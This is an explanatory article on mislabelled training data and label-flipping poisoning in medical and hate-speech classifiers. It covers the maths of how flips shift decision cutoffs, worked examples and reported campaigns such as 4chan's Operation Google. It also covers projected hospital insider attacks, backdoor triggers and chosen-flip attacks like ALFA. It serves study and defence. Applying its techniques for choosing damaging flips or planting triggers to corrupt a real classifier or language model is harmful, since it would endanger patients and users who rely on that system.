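# Mislabelled training data in medical and hate-speech classifiers: poisoning risks and detection

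## How wrong labels change what a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or comments into "hateful" or "not hateful". Developers build one by supervised learning. They collect training examples, give each a label (the answer the program should give), and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure does not check the labels against the patient or the comment, so a mislabelled example, one whose label is wrong for any reason, counts as much as a correct one. Enough mislabelled examples can teach a classifier to miss disease or misjudge abusive posts.

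Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, then compare it with a threshold, by default 0.5, to reach an answer. Over many similar training examples, the best-fitting score is roughly the share with the positive label. If 60 of every 100 training patients with some pattern of findings are labelled "ill", the score for that pattern settles near 0.6, and the classifier predicts "ill" rather than "healthy" at the default threshold. Wrong labels affect a classifier mainly by moving scores relative to the threshold.

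### Where the labels come from

Some medical labels come directly from clinicians, either as a diagnosis in the record or as a specialist's reading of an image. *Hesitation is defeat* (2025) notes that these labels are scarce and expensive for radiology reports. Developers therefore often use a program to extract labels from the reports and treat its output as the truth. Irvin and colleagues described the best-known program of this kind in *CheXpert* (2019). It searches the summary part of a chest X-ray report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, then marks each mention as positive, negative ("no evidence of pneumothorax") or uncertain ("may represent mild edema"). One positive mention is enough to make the label positive. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) still builds its labels with rules that follow the same scheme.

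Programs that label radiology reports make mistakes, and those mistakes can favour one label. *CheXbert* (2020) lists reports that the CheXpert program marked positive when the right label was uncertain or negative, because its rules did not cover the wording. The program in *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) assigns "negative" to any finding that the report does not mention as positive or uncertain, so a finding the radiologist saw but left out would presumably be wrongly labelled negative. Two programs can also give the same report different labels. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) ran two of them over its reports and kept a separate category for cases where the labels differed.

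Hate-speech labels usually come from annotators whom a company or research group pays to read and judge posts. Platforms can also turn user reports into labels, so that people with a stake in the outcome supply part of the training data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, identify this openness as the root of the security problem, because people who assemble training data often invite outsiders to contribute, whereas conventional computer security keeps outsiders away from a system.

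### Noise, poisoning and what an attacker may want

Label noise means wrong labels that arise without intent, while data poisoning means deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Usage varies, and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) counts adversarial corruption as a source of label noise, along with measurement error and differences between annotators. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) distinguishes the two by how the examples open to corruption are selected, which is by chance under noise and by the attacker, within a budget fixed in advance, under poisoning. This distinction is more useful mathematically than one based on intent, because a fitted model depends on which labels are wrong and not on why.

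The simplest kind of poisoning is label flipping, which changes the labels but not the examples. The flip rate is the share of labels changed. It is hard to interpret without knowing which labels it is a share of, because 30% of the "ill" labels can be less than 6% of the whole training set. Flips are called one-sided when they all go in the same direction, such as from "ill" to "healthy".

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks by their aim, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), divides them in much the same way. An attacker may want to make a model perform so badly overall that its owner abandons it. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on a spam filter in which messages labelled as spam contain many words from ordinary mail, so the filter starts to block ordinary mail. According to NIST, degrading a model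 this broadly by flipping labels can require mislabelling a large share of the training data, and the damage usually shows in the standard performance figures.

Targeted poisoning changes a classifier's results for one case or one group and leaves the rest unchanged. If the target is a small group, even a large error there barely changes the average over everybody. NIST describes such attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

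The remaining aim is to create a backdoor by planting a trigger, such as a word or mark, in training examples so that the model links it to a chosen label. BadNets, a 2017 paper, demonstrated this by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the chosen class but handled ordinary images normally, so a test set without the patch would not expose the backdoor.

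### Why the direction of the flips matters

Let h be the true probability that a patient with certain findings has the disease. Even when every label is right, h can be far from both 0 and 1, because two patients with identical records may differ in whether they are ill. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) distinguishes this uncertainty from the extra uncertainty that labelling adds.

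Suppose that flips hit a random share r of all labels, in both directions. A patient can then carry the label "ill" in two ways. Either the patient is ill and the label survived, which has probability h(1 − r), or the patient is healthy and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − h)r. The learned probability is the sum:

h(1 − r) + (1 − h)r = (1 − 2r)h + r

At h = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for any r. When r is below 0.5 it also rises with h, so every patient stays on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff. However, the scores move towards 0.5. With r = 0.3, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.34.

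If only "ill" labels are flipped, r is the share of that class that is mislabelled. Healthy patients keep their labels, so the learned probability of illness is (1 − r)h, where h is the true probability. This reaches 0.5 only when h = 0.5/(1 − r). At r = 0.3, the threshold for h rises from 0.50 to 0.71, and patients whose true probability lies between those values are classified as healthy. At r = 0.4, the threshold is 0.83. At r = 0.5, it reaches 1, and the classifier in effect stops classifying anyone as ill.

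Both results are cases of one straight-line relation between true and learned probability, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels*, write down for any pair of flip rates. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, work out where the cut lands. If a share a of the "ill" labels turns to "healthy" and a share b of the "healthy" labels turns to "ill", with a + b below 1, the cut sits at

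h = (0.5 − b)/(1 − a − b)

Setting a = 0 and b = 0.3 flips labels in the opposite direction and gives a cut of 0.29. For a hate-speech classifier, h can be the share of careful readers who would find a comment hateful. Flipping labels only from "not hateful" to "hateful" at this rate would then make the classifier flag even comments that only 3 or 4 readers in 10 find hateful.

The formula also shows that random one-sided flips at a rate below one half change the classifier's call only for borderline cases. If a disease showed so plainly that h was always 0 or 1, a flip rate of 0.3 would lower the score of every ill patient from 1 to 0.7 and change no calls. Several reassuring theorems in Diochnos apply to this setting, where a fixed rule determines every true label. One of them covers an adversary who may choose the labels of examples picked at random. Learning is then no harder than under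 purely random flips, even when nearly half of the examples are picked. Disease risk and offensiveness are seldom so clear-cut, so the direction of the flips matters for both.

### A worked example with 1,000 patients

In this example, 1,000 patients fall into three groups, and a very large training set has the same make-up. The last three columns show the score a well-fitted classifier gives each group when the training labels are correct, when 30% of all labels are flipped in both directions, and when 30% of the "ill" labels are flipped to "healthy".

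| Group | Patients | Truly ill | Score, correct labels | Score, two-sided flips | Score, one-sided flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.035 |
| Borderline | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.385 |
| High risk | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.665 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier classifies the borderline group as ill in the first two situations and healthy in the third. The next table compares these results with the patients' true state.

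| | Correct labels | Two-sided flips | One-sided flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, share of whole training set | 0% | 30% | 5.7% |
| Ill, called ill (right) | 150 | 150 | 95 |
| Ill, called healthy (wrong) | 40 | 40 | 95 |
| Healthy, called healthy (right) | 760 | 760 | 805 |
| Healthy, called ill (wrong) | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Sensitivity | 78.9% | 78.9% | 50.0% |
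| Specificity | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| Precision | 75.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, drops by one percentage point, but sensitivity (also called recall), the share of truly ill patients that the classifier finds, falls from 79% to 50%. Accuracy changes little because the classifier misses 55 more ill patients but raises 45 fewer false alarms, so it makes only 10 more errors in total. Specificity, the share of healthy patients that the classifier calls healthy, improves, and so does precision, the share of "ill" calls that are right. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls less steeply than recall because precision rises.

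AUC does not change. It is the chance that a random ill patient scores above a random healthy one (a tie counts as half), so it depends only on the order of the scores, and multiplying every score by 0.7 preserves that order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper about classifying telescope data, makes the general point that when flips depend only on the true class, the ranking can be learned from the noisy labels and the only difficulty is choosing the cutoff. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a related proof that optimising AUC on corrupted labels leads to the same best classifier as optimising it on clean ones. Resetting the cutoff can therefore help, but monitoring AUC won't reveal the problem. Of the figures NIST lists for monitoring general degradation (accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC), only recall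 and F1 would raise much suspicion for the one-sided flips in this example.

A developer who doesn't compute recall can miss this damage, and wrong labels in the test set can mislead them further. Suppose the test patients' labels come from the same faulty source, so 30% of the "ill" labels there are wrong too. Against those labels, the classifier trained on the one-sided flips scores 90.0% accuracy and the one trained on correct labels scores 87.7%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would keep the first.

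With an estimate of the flip rate r, the repair is easy in principle: lowering the cutoff on the learned score to 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.35 here, puts the borderline group back among the ill. A lower cutoff is often justified for a separate reason, since a missed case tends to do more harm than a false alarm. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) derives an optimal cutoff of 1/3 when a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm. That cutoff would also classify the borderline group in the example as ill, since its score is 0.385, but the same flips would then make the classifier miss patients with true probabilities between 0.33 and 0.48.

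### Flips that do not fall at random

In the example, the one-sided flips fall evenly over all ill patients, giving 57 wrong labels for every 1,000. Most of them don't change any of the classifier's decisions. The borderline score of 0.55 needs to drop only a little over 0.05 to fall below the cutoff, so 6 flips in that group, 0.6% of the whole training set, would do the same damage as the 57. Attackers can use algorithms to choose which labels to flip, but accidental errors can also cluster, because reports on doubtful cases contain more hedged language, which is hard for report-reading programs to interpret. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes noise that depends on the individual case as more realistic than noise that depends only on the class.

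An attacker who can choose which labels to corrupt, rather than waiting for chance opportunities, can make a classifier wrong even on clear-cut cases. Diochnos gives an example using a simple family of yes-or-no rules, where a fixed rule determines every true label. The attacker picks a region of cases and flips just over half of the labels inside it. The rule that best fits the corrupted data is then wrong on the entire region, so corrupting slightly more than 5% of a sufficiently large training set can produce an error rate of 10%.

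### Small data sets and memorised labels

The formulas for the learned probability assume ample data and a well-fitted model, one whose scores match the true frequencies of the labels. Zheng and colleagues state this as a condition of their theorem, but a classifier may have too little training data or be poorly fitted.

Two-sided flips become harmful when there is little training data. They leave the borderline group at 0.52, only just on the right side of the cut. If the training set holds 100 such patients, chance alone pushes the share of "ill" labels below one half about 31% of the time, compared with 13% with correct labels. With 10,000 such patients, this practically never happens. Diochnos gives the general result that the number of examples sufficient for learning grows as 1/(1 − 2r) grows. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and at r = 0.3 the margins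 are 0.4 times as wide as with correct labels, so the same reliability takes about six times as many examples. More data is therefore a reasonable answer to two-sided flips, but it doesn't help against one-sided flips, because a larger sample only brings the borderline score closer to 0.385.

A large neural network can also fit its training labels too closely. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which deep networks reached zero training error on completely random labels and then failed on new examples. The usual precautions against overfitting did not help. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports the same tendency with one-directional errors in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The experimenters moved 40% of the labels in each of five classes to a similar class, for instance from "truck" to "automobile". After 40 passes through the data,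 the model reproduced the wrong label for 99.3% to 100% of the mislabelled training examples they tracked. A well-fitted model in the sense of the formulas would have favoured the correct class for clear pictures, since 60% of the labels in those classes were still right.

When a model memorises wrong labels, the harm extends beyond borderline cases. An extreme case is a model that copies the label of the most similar training patient. Under two-sided flips of 30% of all labels, it would call a high-risk patient from the example ill only 68% of the time, whereas a well-fitted model would do so every time. The harm also depends on which training patient happens to be most similar. Memorisation makes a model's predictions on its own training examples poor evidence about their labels, which is why cross-validation judges each example with a model that did not train on it.

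## Attempts recorded outside the laboratory

A reported case of data poisoning raises the questions of whether anyone intended it, whether wrong labels or planted examples reached the training data, and whether a classifier got worse as a result. Intent is often easy to establish, because people who organise such campaigns on open message boards say what they want. The other two are much harder to check, because most training data stay inside companies and hospitals.

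### Operation Google

In September 2016 Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was promoting Conversation AI, a machine-learning tool for spotting abusive comments. Jigsaw's president, Jared Cohen, claimed it recognised abuse far more accurately than keyword filters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google subsidiary Jigsaw uses machine learning to fight online harassment* (2016). On 22 September a thread on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" forum of the anonymous message board 4chan, called on users to sabotage such tools by replacing slurs with the names of companies and products. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) lists "Google" for Black people, "Skype" for Jews and "Bing" for Chinese people among the code words.

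The code's organisers originally intended to corrupt training data. Couts explained in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* that they wanted everyone to know what the words meant, so that Conversation AI would learn to treat "Google" as a slur and Google would end up censoring its own name. Much of the press instead treated the code as evasion, an attempt to get a disguised post past a classifier that has already been trained. The organisers' plan did not remain the common aim for long. The New Statesman found participants who already doubted that it would work and now simply wanted to turn the company's name into a racist insult as revenge.

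The campaign was also small. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of /pol/, measured its spread. On the forum, "google" appeared at more than five times its usual rate on 22 September, but the burst was over by 26 September. Use of the slurs that "google" and "skype" stood for did not noticeably change. On Twitter, the study counted five hashtags linked to the campaign in a 1% sample of public tweets. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets, or roughly 500 tweets in all. Hashtags understate the use of the code words, however. Magu and colleagues collected tweets from 23 September to 18 October and labelled 1,048 of them as hateful uses of the code, which peaked around 4 October.

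Published descriptions of Conversation AI's training data name sources other than 4chan users' tweets. In December 2016, the system was learning from 18 million New York Times comments and the categories in which comments get rejected, according to MIT Technology Review's *If Only AI Could Save Us from Ourselves* (2016). *Can Artificial Intelligence Silence Internet Trolls?* (Roberts, 2017) adds Wikipedia as a source. For Perspective, the public scoring service that came out of this work in early 2017, Jigsaw and Google had panels of ten people rate comments, according to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). The tweets had no obvious way into these data, but some could still have got in, because Jigsaw did not document its data sources and labelling procedures, an omission that *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) criticises.

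Even if campaign posts had reached the annotators, the posters could not have changed any labels. An annotator who recognised the code would correctly label an abusive post about "googles" toxic. A classifier would flag the word itself at the default threshold only if more than half of the training comments that mention Google in similar wording were toxic. Newspaper readers often mention Google innocently, so even a few thousand hostile posts would fall far short. An annotator who missed the code would mislabel the post as "not toxic", but that would teach the classifier to let coded abuse through, which is the opposite of making Google censor its own name.

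Researchers trained at least one classifier on these posts in order to detect them. Magu and colleagues used the 1,048 hateful tweets and 951 harmless ones that also contained the code words to train a simple model based only on which words occur in a tweet. In cross-validation, it classified 79.4% of the tweets correctly, missing 175 of the hateful ones (17%) and flagging 236 of the harmless ones (25%). The researchers had chosen about equal numbers of each kind, which is the mix the campaign would have needed in Google's training data. With correct labels, the model still distinguished most of the harmless tweets from the abuse.

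Couts predicted that the plan would fail because Conversation AI could distinguish racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones. Early experience with the system gives little support to this reasoning. The New Statesman cites a Wired journalist who got an attack score of 98 out of 100 for a harmless idiom containing a swear word, and according to MIT Technology Review the system often flagged comments that merely quoted Donald Trump. The plan probably did fail, though, because the campaign was tiny and aimed at data that Jigsaw wasn't known to collect. Nobody has shown that the classifier got worse. The New Statesman and Kantrowitz (*Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*) both asked Google for comment, but neither article includes a reply.

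### Tay

Kantrowitz found that some of the 4chan users discussing Operation Google cited Tay as proof that racists could manipulate an AI system. Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. The New Statesman attributes Tay's downfall to 4chan but does not explain how 4chan caused it.

The chatbot Tay was not a classifier, so its users had no labels to flip. People often cite it as a case of data poisoning, and some users seem clearly to have been hostile, but it is uncertain whether the episode was poisoning of any kind. A chatbot may post an offensive sentence because it has learned from many like it, or because a user has just typed one and asked it to repeat or answer it. Only the first involves corrupted training data, and the offensive messages alone don't show which happened. Tay is better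 evidence that hostile users will turn up quickly when a company lets the public talk to a learning system than it is evidence about wrong labels.

### False reports and feedback

Users cannot control labels by posting strange messages, but they might by reporting other people's messages if the platform treats reports as labels. In *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, Ferdinan and Kocoń describe groups that report content on a chosen topic as offensive for political or ideological reasons. They consider such reports a particular problem when used to train general hate-speech filters, but give no example of a filter damaged by false reports.

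False reports flip labels in one direction, from "not hateful" to "hateful", and a group can concentrate them on one subject. Suppose that a training set of a million comments includes 2,000 harmless comments about some minority, and a group falsely reports 800 of them. If the platform takes every report as a label, the flip rate is 0.08% of the whole training set but 40% of the harmless comments on that subject. The formula for the cut then gives (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. If the false reports fall at random within the subject and the model has learned to treat it separately, the classifier would flag comments on the subject that as few as one careful reader in six finds hateful. A platform can avoid most of these false labels by having a reviewer judge each reported comment and using the reviewer's decision as the label.

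There is good evidence that hostile groups can coordinate on the scale this would take. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* compared the timing of comments on 19,568 YouTube videos with activity in the 10,809 /pol/ threads that linked to them. For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was active. Videos whose comments coincided more closely with thread activity received more hateful comments and tended to share commenters with other videos. Outside researchers could study these raids because the comments were public. User reports are normally visible only to the platform, so outsiders can't study false reporting in the same way, and a lack of published cases would be only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

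Feedback features give users a more direct way to propose labels. Hosseini and colleagues noticed that Perspective's demonstration page let visitors give feedback on a sentence's toxicity score. They inferred that the model might update itself with this data, in which case an attacker could submit false labels and train it to give certain phrases low scores, but they did not test this. Most of their work concerns evasion. On 24 February 2017, for instance, they misspelled "idiot" as "idiiot" in one sentence and its score on the page fell from 84% to 20%.

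APIs.guru's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API* page, last updated in February 2023, describes a function for submitting corrections "to improve Perspective over time". Jigsaw therefore did intend to use the feedback, but the page does not show whether a person checked corrections before they went into training. Whether the attack would work depends on that check. Outsiders have little time left to find out, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

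### Dishonest annotators

Annotators have the most direct control over labels. Ferdinan and Kocoń simulated dishonest annotators in a laboratory study presented at a 2023 workshop. The study covered sentiment in Reddit comments rather than hate speech, but the problem is similar because both tasks depend on personal judgement.

The data came from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 comments that 82 annotators had labelled with emotions, with up to five annotators per comment. Ferdinan and Kocoń grouped the emotions into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. They then chose 15 very common words, including "guy", "god" and "government". For each comment containing one of these words, they replaced the answers of any simulated dishonest annotator with "negative" alone.

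They compared an ordinary language model, which receives only the text, with two personalised models that also receive information about who gave each answer. User-ID adds the annotator's identity to the text, while HuBi-Medium learns a numerical profile of each annotator and an adjustment for each word. Researchers developed such models to handle honest disagreement among annotators, and the experimenters hoped the models would attribute the false answers to the people who gave them. All tests used only the honest annotators' answers. The score was R², the share of the variation in those answers that a model's predictions account for.

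In the first experiment, every comment contained one of the chosen words, and half of the annotators were dishonest. The experimenters varied how often those annotators falsified their answers.

| How often a dishonest annotator falsifies | R², text-only model | R², User-ID model |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.9% | 28.2% |
| 37.5% of the time | 19.7% | 27.5% |
| 50% of the time | 13.6% | 26.7% |

If annotators contribute about equally, roughly a quarter of all answers in the last row are false. At that level, the text-only model has lost almost half of its score, while the personalised model has lost about one and a half points.

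The second experiment was less favourable to the personalised models. Only half of the comments contained a chosen word, and the dishonest annotators falsified every answer on those comments. They now made up between 0% and 50% of all annotators. With up to 30% dishonest annotators, the three models did not differ significantly. The text-only model had the highest average at 10% and 20%, partly because removing "neutral" from the answers happened to match what most honest annotators thought of those comments. Both personalised models were clearly better than the text-only model at 40%, but only HuBi-Medium was at 50%.

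Knowing who gave each answer therefore helps mainly when many annotators are dishonest. When few are, majority voting is much simpler and works well. If five randomly chosen annotators judge each comment and the honest ones all agree, 10% dishonest annotators can outvote the honest ones on about 0.9% of the comments they target. This rises to 16% when 30% of annotators are dishonest, and to 32% when 40% are. Ferdinan and Kocoń trained on individual answers, so their results don't show how much the personalised models would add to majority voting.

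A personalised model predicts how a particular person would judge a comment, but a platform deciding whether to remove a post needs one decision for everybody. Although the model keeps dishonest annotators' answers from spreading to other people's predictions, the platform still has to choose whose predictions to use, and unlike the experimenters, it does not know which annotators are honest.

### Projected attacks on medical systems

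In medicine, the people with access to training data are mostly staff. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who maintain electronic records, clinical data analysts and research coordinators among those who could add corrupted data through their ordinary work. They would not need access to the model's code or the computers that train it.

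The analysis constructs eight attack scenarios from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. Abtahi calls the scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". The table's confidence column gives Abtahi's own ratings. "Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that it is an extrapolation with considerable uncertainty.

| System | Who might act | Projected harm | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
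|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detection on X-rays | Insider with access to the image archive | Missed pneumonia in particular groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model for clinical advice | Insider with access to feedback data | Biased drug recommendations | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduling | Insider with system access | Schedules that favour some providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
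| Pathology classifier trained by several hospitals together | One compromised institution | Misclassified rare cancers | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Software that writes up consultations | Group of people posing as patients | Corrupted records that later models learn from | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | Bias towards certain centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
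| Triage in a crisis | Insider with access to past crisis records | Lower priority for certain groups | More than 1 year | Low |
| Pretrained model sold to many hospitals | State attacker, vendor's insider or competitor | 50–200 institutions affected together | More than 1 year | Medium |

Abtahi gives no scenario a "high" rating, which is reserved for those directly supported by studies relevant to health care. Only the X-ray and pathology systems are clearly classifiers of the kind discussed so far. The scenarios closest to label flipping are organ allocation and crisis triage, in which an insider alters past decisions, outcomes or survival estimates. The fake patients resemble Operation Google in that they would supply misleading examples for an honest clinician to record. Abtahi notes that the fake-patient scenario has no precedent.

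Abtahi describes the detection times as expert judgement informed by the laboratory studies, but a later summary in the same paper lists "6 to 12 months, or potentially never" among the empirical findings, even though nobody measured these times in a hospital. They are guesses about how soon routine monitoring or a study of patient outcomes would turn up something suspicious, so a hospital that regularly had specialists re-label part of its training data might find the problem sooner.

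Some of the guesses have a clearer basis than others. Detecting a small bias in organ allocation could plausibly take several years, because the United States performs about 40,000 transplants a year and differences in survival take years to appear. Abtahi also mentions a real bias that lasted for decades. A formula for kidney function that included race delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022. The formula was publicly known, so the case shows how slowly medicine can correct a known bias but gives little indication of how long a hidden one would last.

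Abtahi expects the main difficulty in the X-ray scenario to be that the errors look familiar. If a classifier misses more pneumonia in one group of patients, a hospital may attribute this to existing inequalities in health care and never examine the training data. Abtahi proposes running several models side by side, including older versions of the same one, and having radiologists review the cases on which the models disagree. A sudden rise in disagreement about one group would justify looking for poisoning, although an ordinary change in medical practice could produce a similar pattern. Abtahi presents the scheme as a theoretical proposal and has not tested it in a clinic.

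The paper claims that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough for an attack to succeed, whatever the size of the data set. This and its other estimates of how easily attacks succeed come from laboratory experiments, some on standard collections of ordinary photographs. Abtahi selected the studies for their experiments and did not set out to survey incidents at hospitals, so the analysis can't show how often, if ever, anyone has tried to poison a medical classifier.

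## Flipped diagnoses in breast-cancer and diabetes records

Abtahi's hospital scenarios are projections, so measuring how badly wrong labels damage a medical classifier requires experiments. Researchers take a public set of patient records, flip some of the labels, train a classifier on the result and test it on records with correct labels. In *Prevention of Data Poisonous Threats on Machine Learning Models in e-Health*, Alruwaili and Moulahi (2025) flipped 5%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the labels in breast-cancer and diabetes records.

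Several related studies use the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which describe 569 tumours (212 malignant and 357 benign) by 30 measurements each, taken from images of the cells. A wrong label is hard to spot in such data because a row of 30 numbers means little without expert knowledge, whereas almost anyone can see that a photograph of a dog is mislabelled "cat" (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023, *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*).

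### What flip rates of 5, 25, 50 and 75% do

If labels in both classes are flipped at random, the learned probability is (1 − 2r)h + r, where r is the share of all labels flipped and h is the true probability of disease. At r = 0.5, the term with h disappears and every patient scores 0.5. A benign tumour is then as likely to be labelled "malignant" as a malignant one, so no training method can learn anything about the disease from these labels. At r = 0.75, the classifier learns to call ill patients healthy and vice versa.

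The next table applies the formula to 455 training records, 80% of the Wisconsin data. It assumes that the classifier would be right 95% of the time if trained on correct labels, and that there is enough data for the scores to match the formula.

| Labels flipped, share of whole training set | Labels flipped, number | Score when h = 0.95 | Score when h = 0.05 | Accuracy on correct test labels | Accuracy on test labels flipped at the same rate |
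|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 25% | 114 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 95% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 228 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 341 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 5% | 72.5% |

The data with 75% of labels flipped contain the same amount of information as the data with 25% flipped, because swapping every label turns one into the other. A developer with even a few dozen reliable labels would notice an accuracy of 5% at once and could repair the classifier by reversing its answers. The problem is harder to see if the test labels come from the same corrupted source, because the reversed classifier then scores 72.5%, the same as the one trained on 25% flips.

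Of the four rates, only 5% looks like a plausible attack. An insider could easily change 23 diagnoses in a small research data set. A rate of 25% is more like very careless labelling than sabotage. Changing 228 diagnoses (50%) would destroy the data, and changing 341 (75%) would be worse for the attacker than stopping at half. The 50% and 75% settings are useful for checking an experiment because the right answer is known in advance. If a classifier scores well above 50% on correct test labels after half the training labels are flipped at random, there is probably a mistake in the set-up.

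Even 5% is high for a large data set. Abtahi considers a hypothetical case of 250 poisoned images among a million, or 0.025%, a rate 200 times lower. In 455 records, that rate would be less than one label.

Random flips do more harm than the formula suggests when records are few, as with the borderline patients earlier. This probably affects diabetes data more than breast-cancer data, because most Wisconsin tumours are clearly benign or malignant, while many patients in the diabetes data have an intermediate true probability of the disease.

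### Random flips and chosen flips

An attacker who can choose which labels to flip does more damage with the same number of flips. Much of the early work on such attacks concerns the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight or curved boundary. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is a preliminary study of how well these classifiers withstand such attacks.

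Some flips do more harm than others because of how a support vector machine (SVM) penalises errors. The SVM gives each case a score f, which is positive on the malignant side of the boundary and negative on the benign side, and its size grows with distance from the boundary. Each training example adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − yf), where y is +1 for the label "malignant" and −1 for "benign". A tumour so clearly benign that f = −3 adds no penalty with the correct label, but adds 4 with the wrong one. For a doubtful tumour with f = −0.1, a flip raises the penalty only from 0.9 to 1.1. Training adjusts the boundary to make the total penalty small, so wrong labels on obvious cases shift it much more than wrong labels on doubtful ones.

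*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 conference paper by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, compared four ways of choosing which labels to flip. The first chose at random. The second chose the cases nearest the decision boundary, imitating a careless person who gets the difficult ones wrong. The third chose the cases furthest from the boundary, imitating a malicious person who mislabels the obvious ones. The fourth was the paper's own method, ALFA, which looks for a set of flips that together do the most harm.

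The first experiment used artificial data with 100 training examples, 20 of which had their labels flipped. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, ALFA raised the error rate from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Random flips hardly changed the error rate. Flipping the obvious cases did some harm, though less than ALFA, and flipping the difficult cases did the least.

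This result differs from the earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which flips in the borderline group were the most harmful, because the classifier and the direction of the flips are different. In that example, the classifier could score each group separately, and all the flips went from "ill" to "healthy". A support vector machine fits one boundary to all the data, and flips of the cases nearest that boundary occur on both sides of it, so their effects probably largely cancel. Flips on difficult cases are therefore fairly harmless only when they go in both directions.

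To measure the gap on medical data, Chang and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in ten data sets, including the Wisconsin tumours. They compared random flips with ALFA and with Falfa, their own faster method. The table gives the accuracy on correct test labels before the flips and the percentage points lost after them, for three of the data sets and the average of all ten.

| Data set | Accuracy before | Lost to random flips | Lost to ALFA | Lost to Falfa |
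|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.0% | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Banknotes | 100.0% | 1.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| Yeast proteins | 65.8% | −0.2 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Average of ten | 87.3% | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

For breast cancer, chosen label flips reduce accuracy about three to four times as much as random ones. The test set has only 114 tumours, so the losses correspond to roughly 3, 8 and 10 additional wrong answers, and with five repetitions the exact ratio is still fairly uncertain. The average over ten data sets is better evidence that the gap is large. Comparing Falfa with random flips is safer than comparing it with ALFA, because the experimenters used a neural network for Falfa and a support vector machine for ALFA.

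The random flips caused a loss of 2.5 points here, though the formula predicts almost none for clear-cut tumours at a flip rate of 10%. This is probably because the network memorised wrong labels. It had two layers of 128 units, and the experimenters trained it on 455 records for up to 400 passes, so it could easily fit individual errors.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report far worse damage at the same flip rate. On many of their ten real data sets, 20 flips among 200 training examples raised the curved-boundary classifier's error to 50%, no better than guessing. Training set size explains part of the difference. They found that damaging this type of classifier takes a larger percentage of flips as the training set grows, and Chang and colleagues used between 455 and 1,600 training examples. Chang and colleagues also tuned their support vector machine by cross-validation, while Xiao, Xiao and Eckert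 used one fixed setting throughout. A classifier trained on few patients with default settings is probably the most vulnerable.

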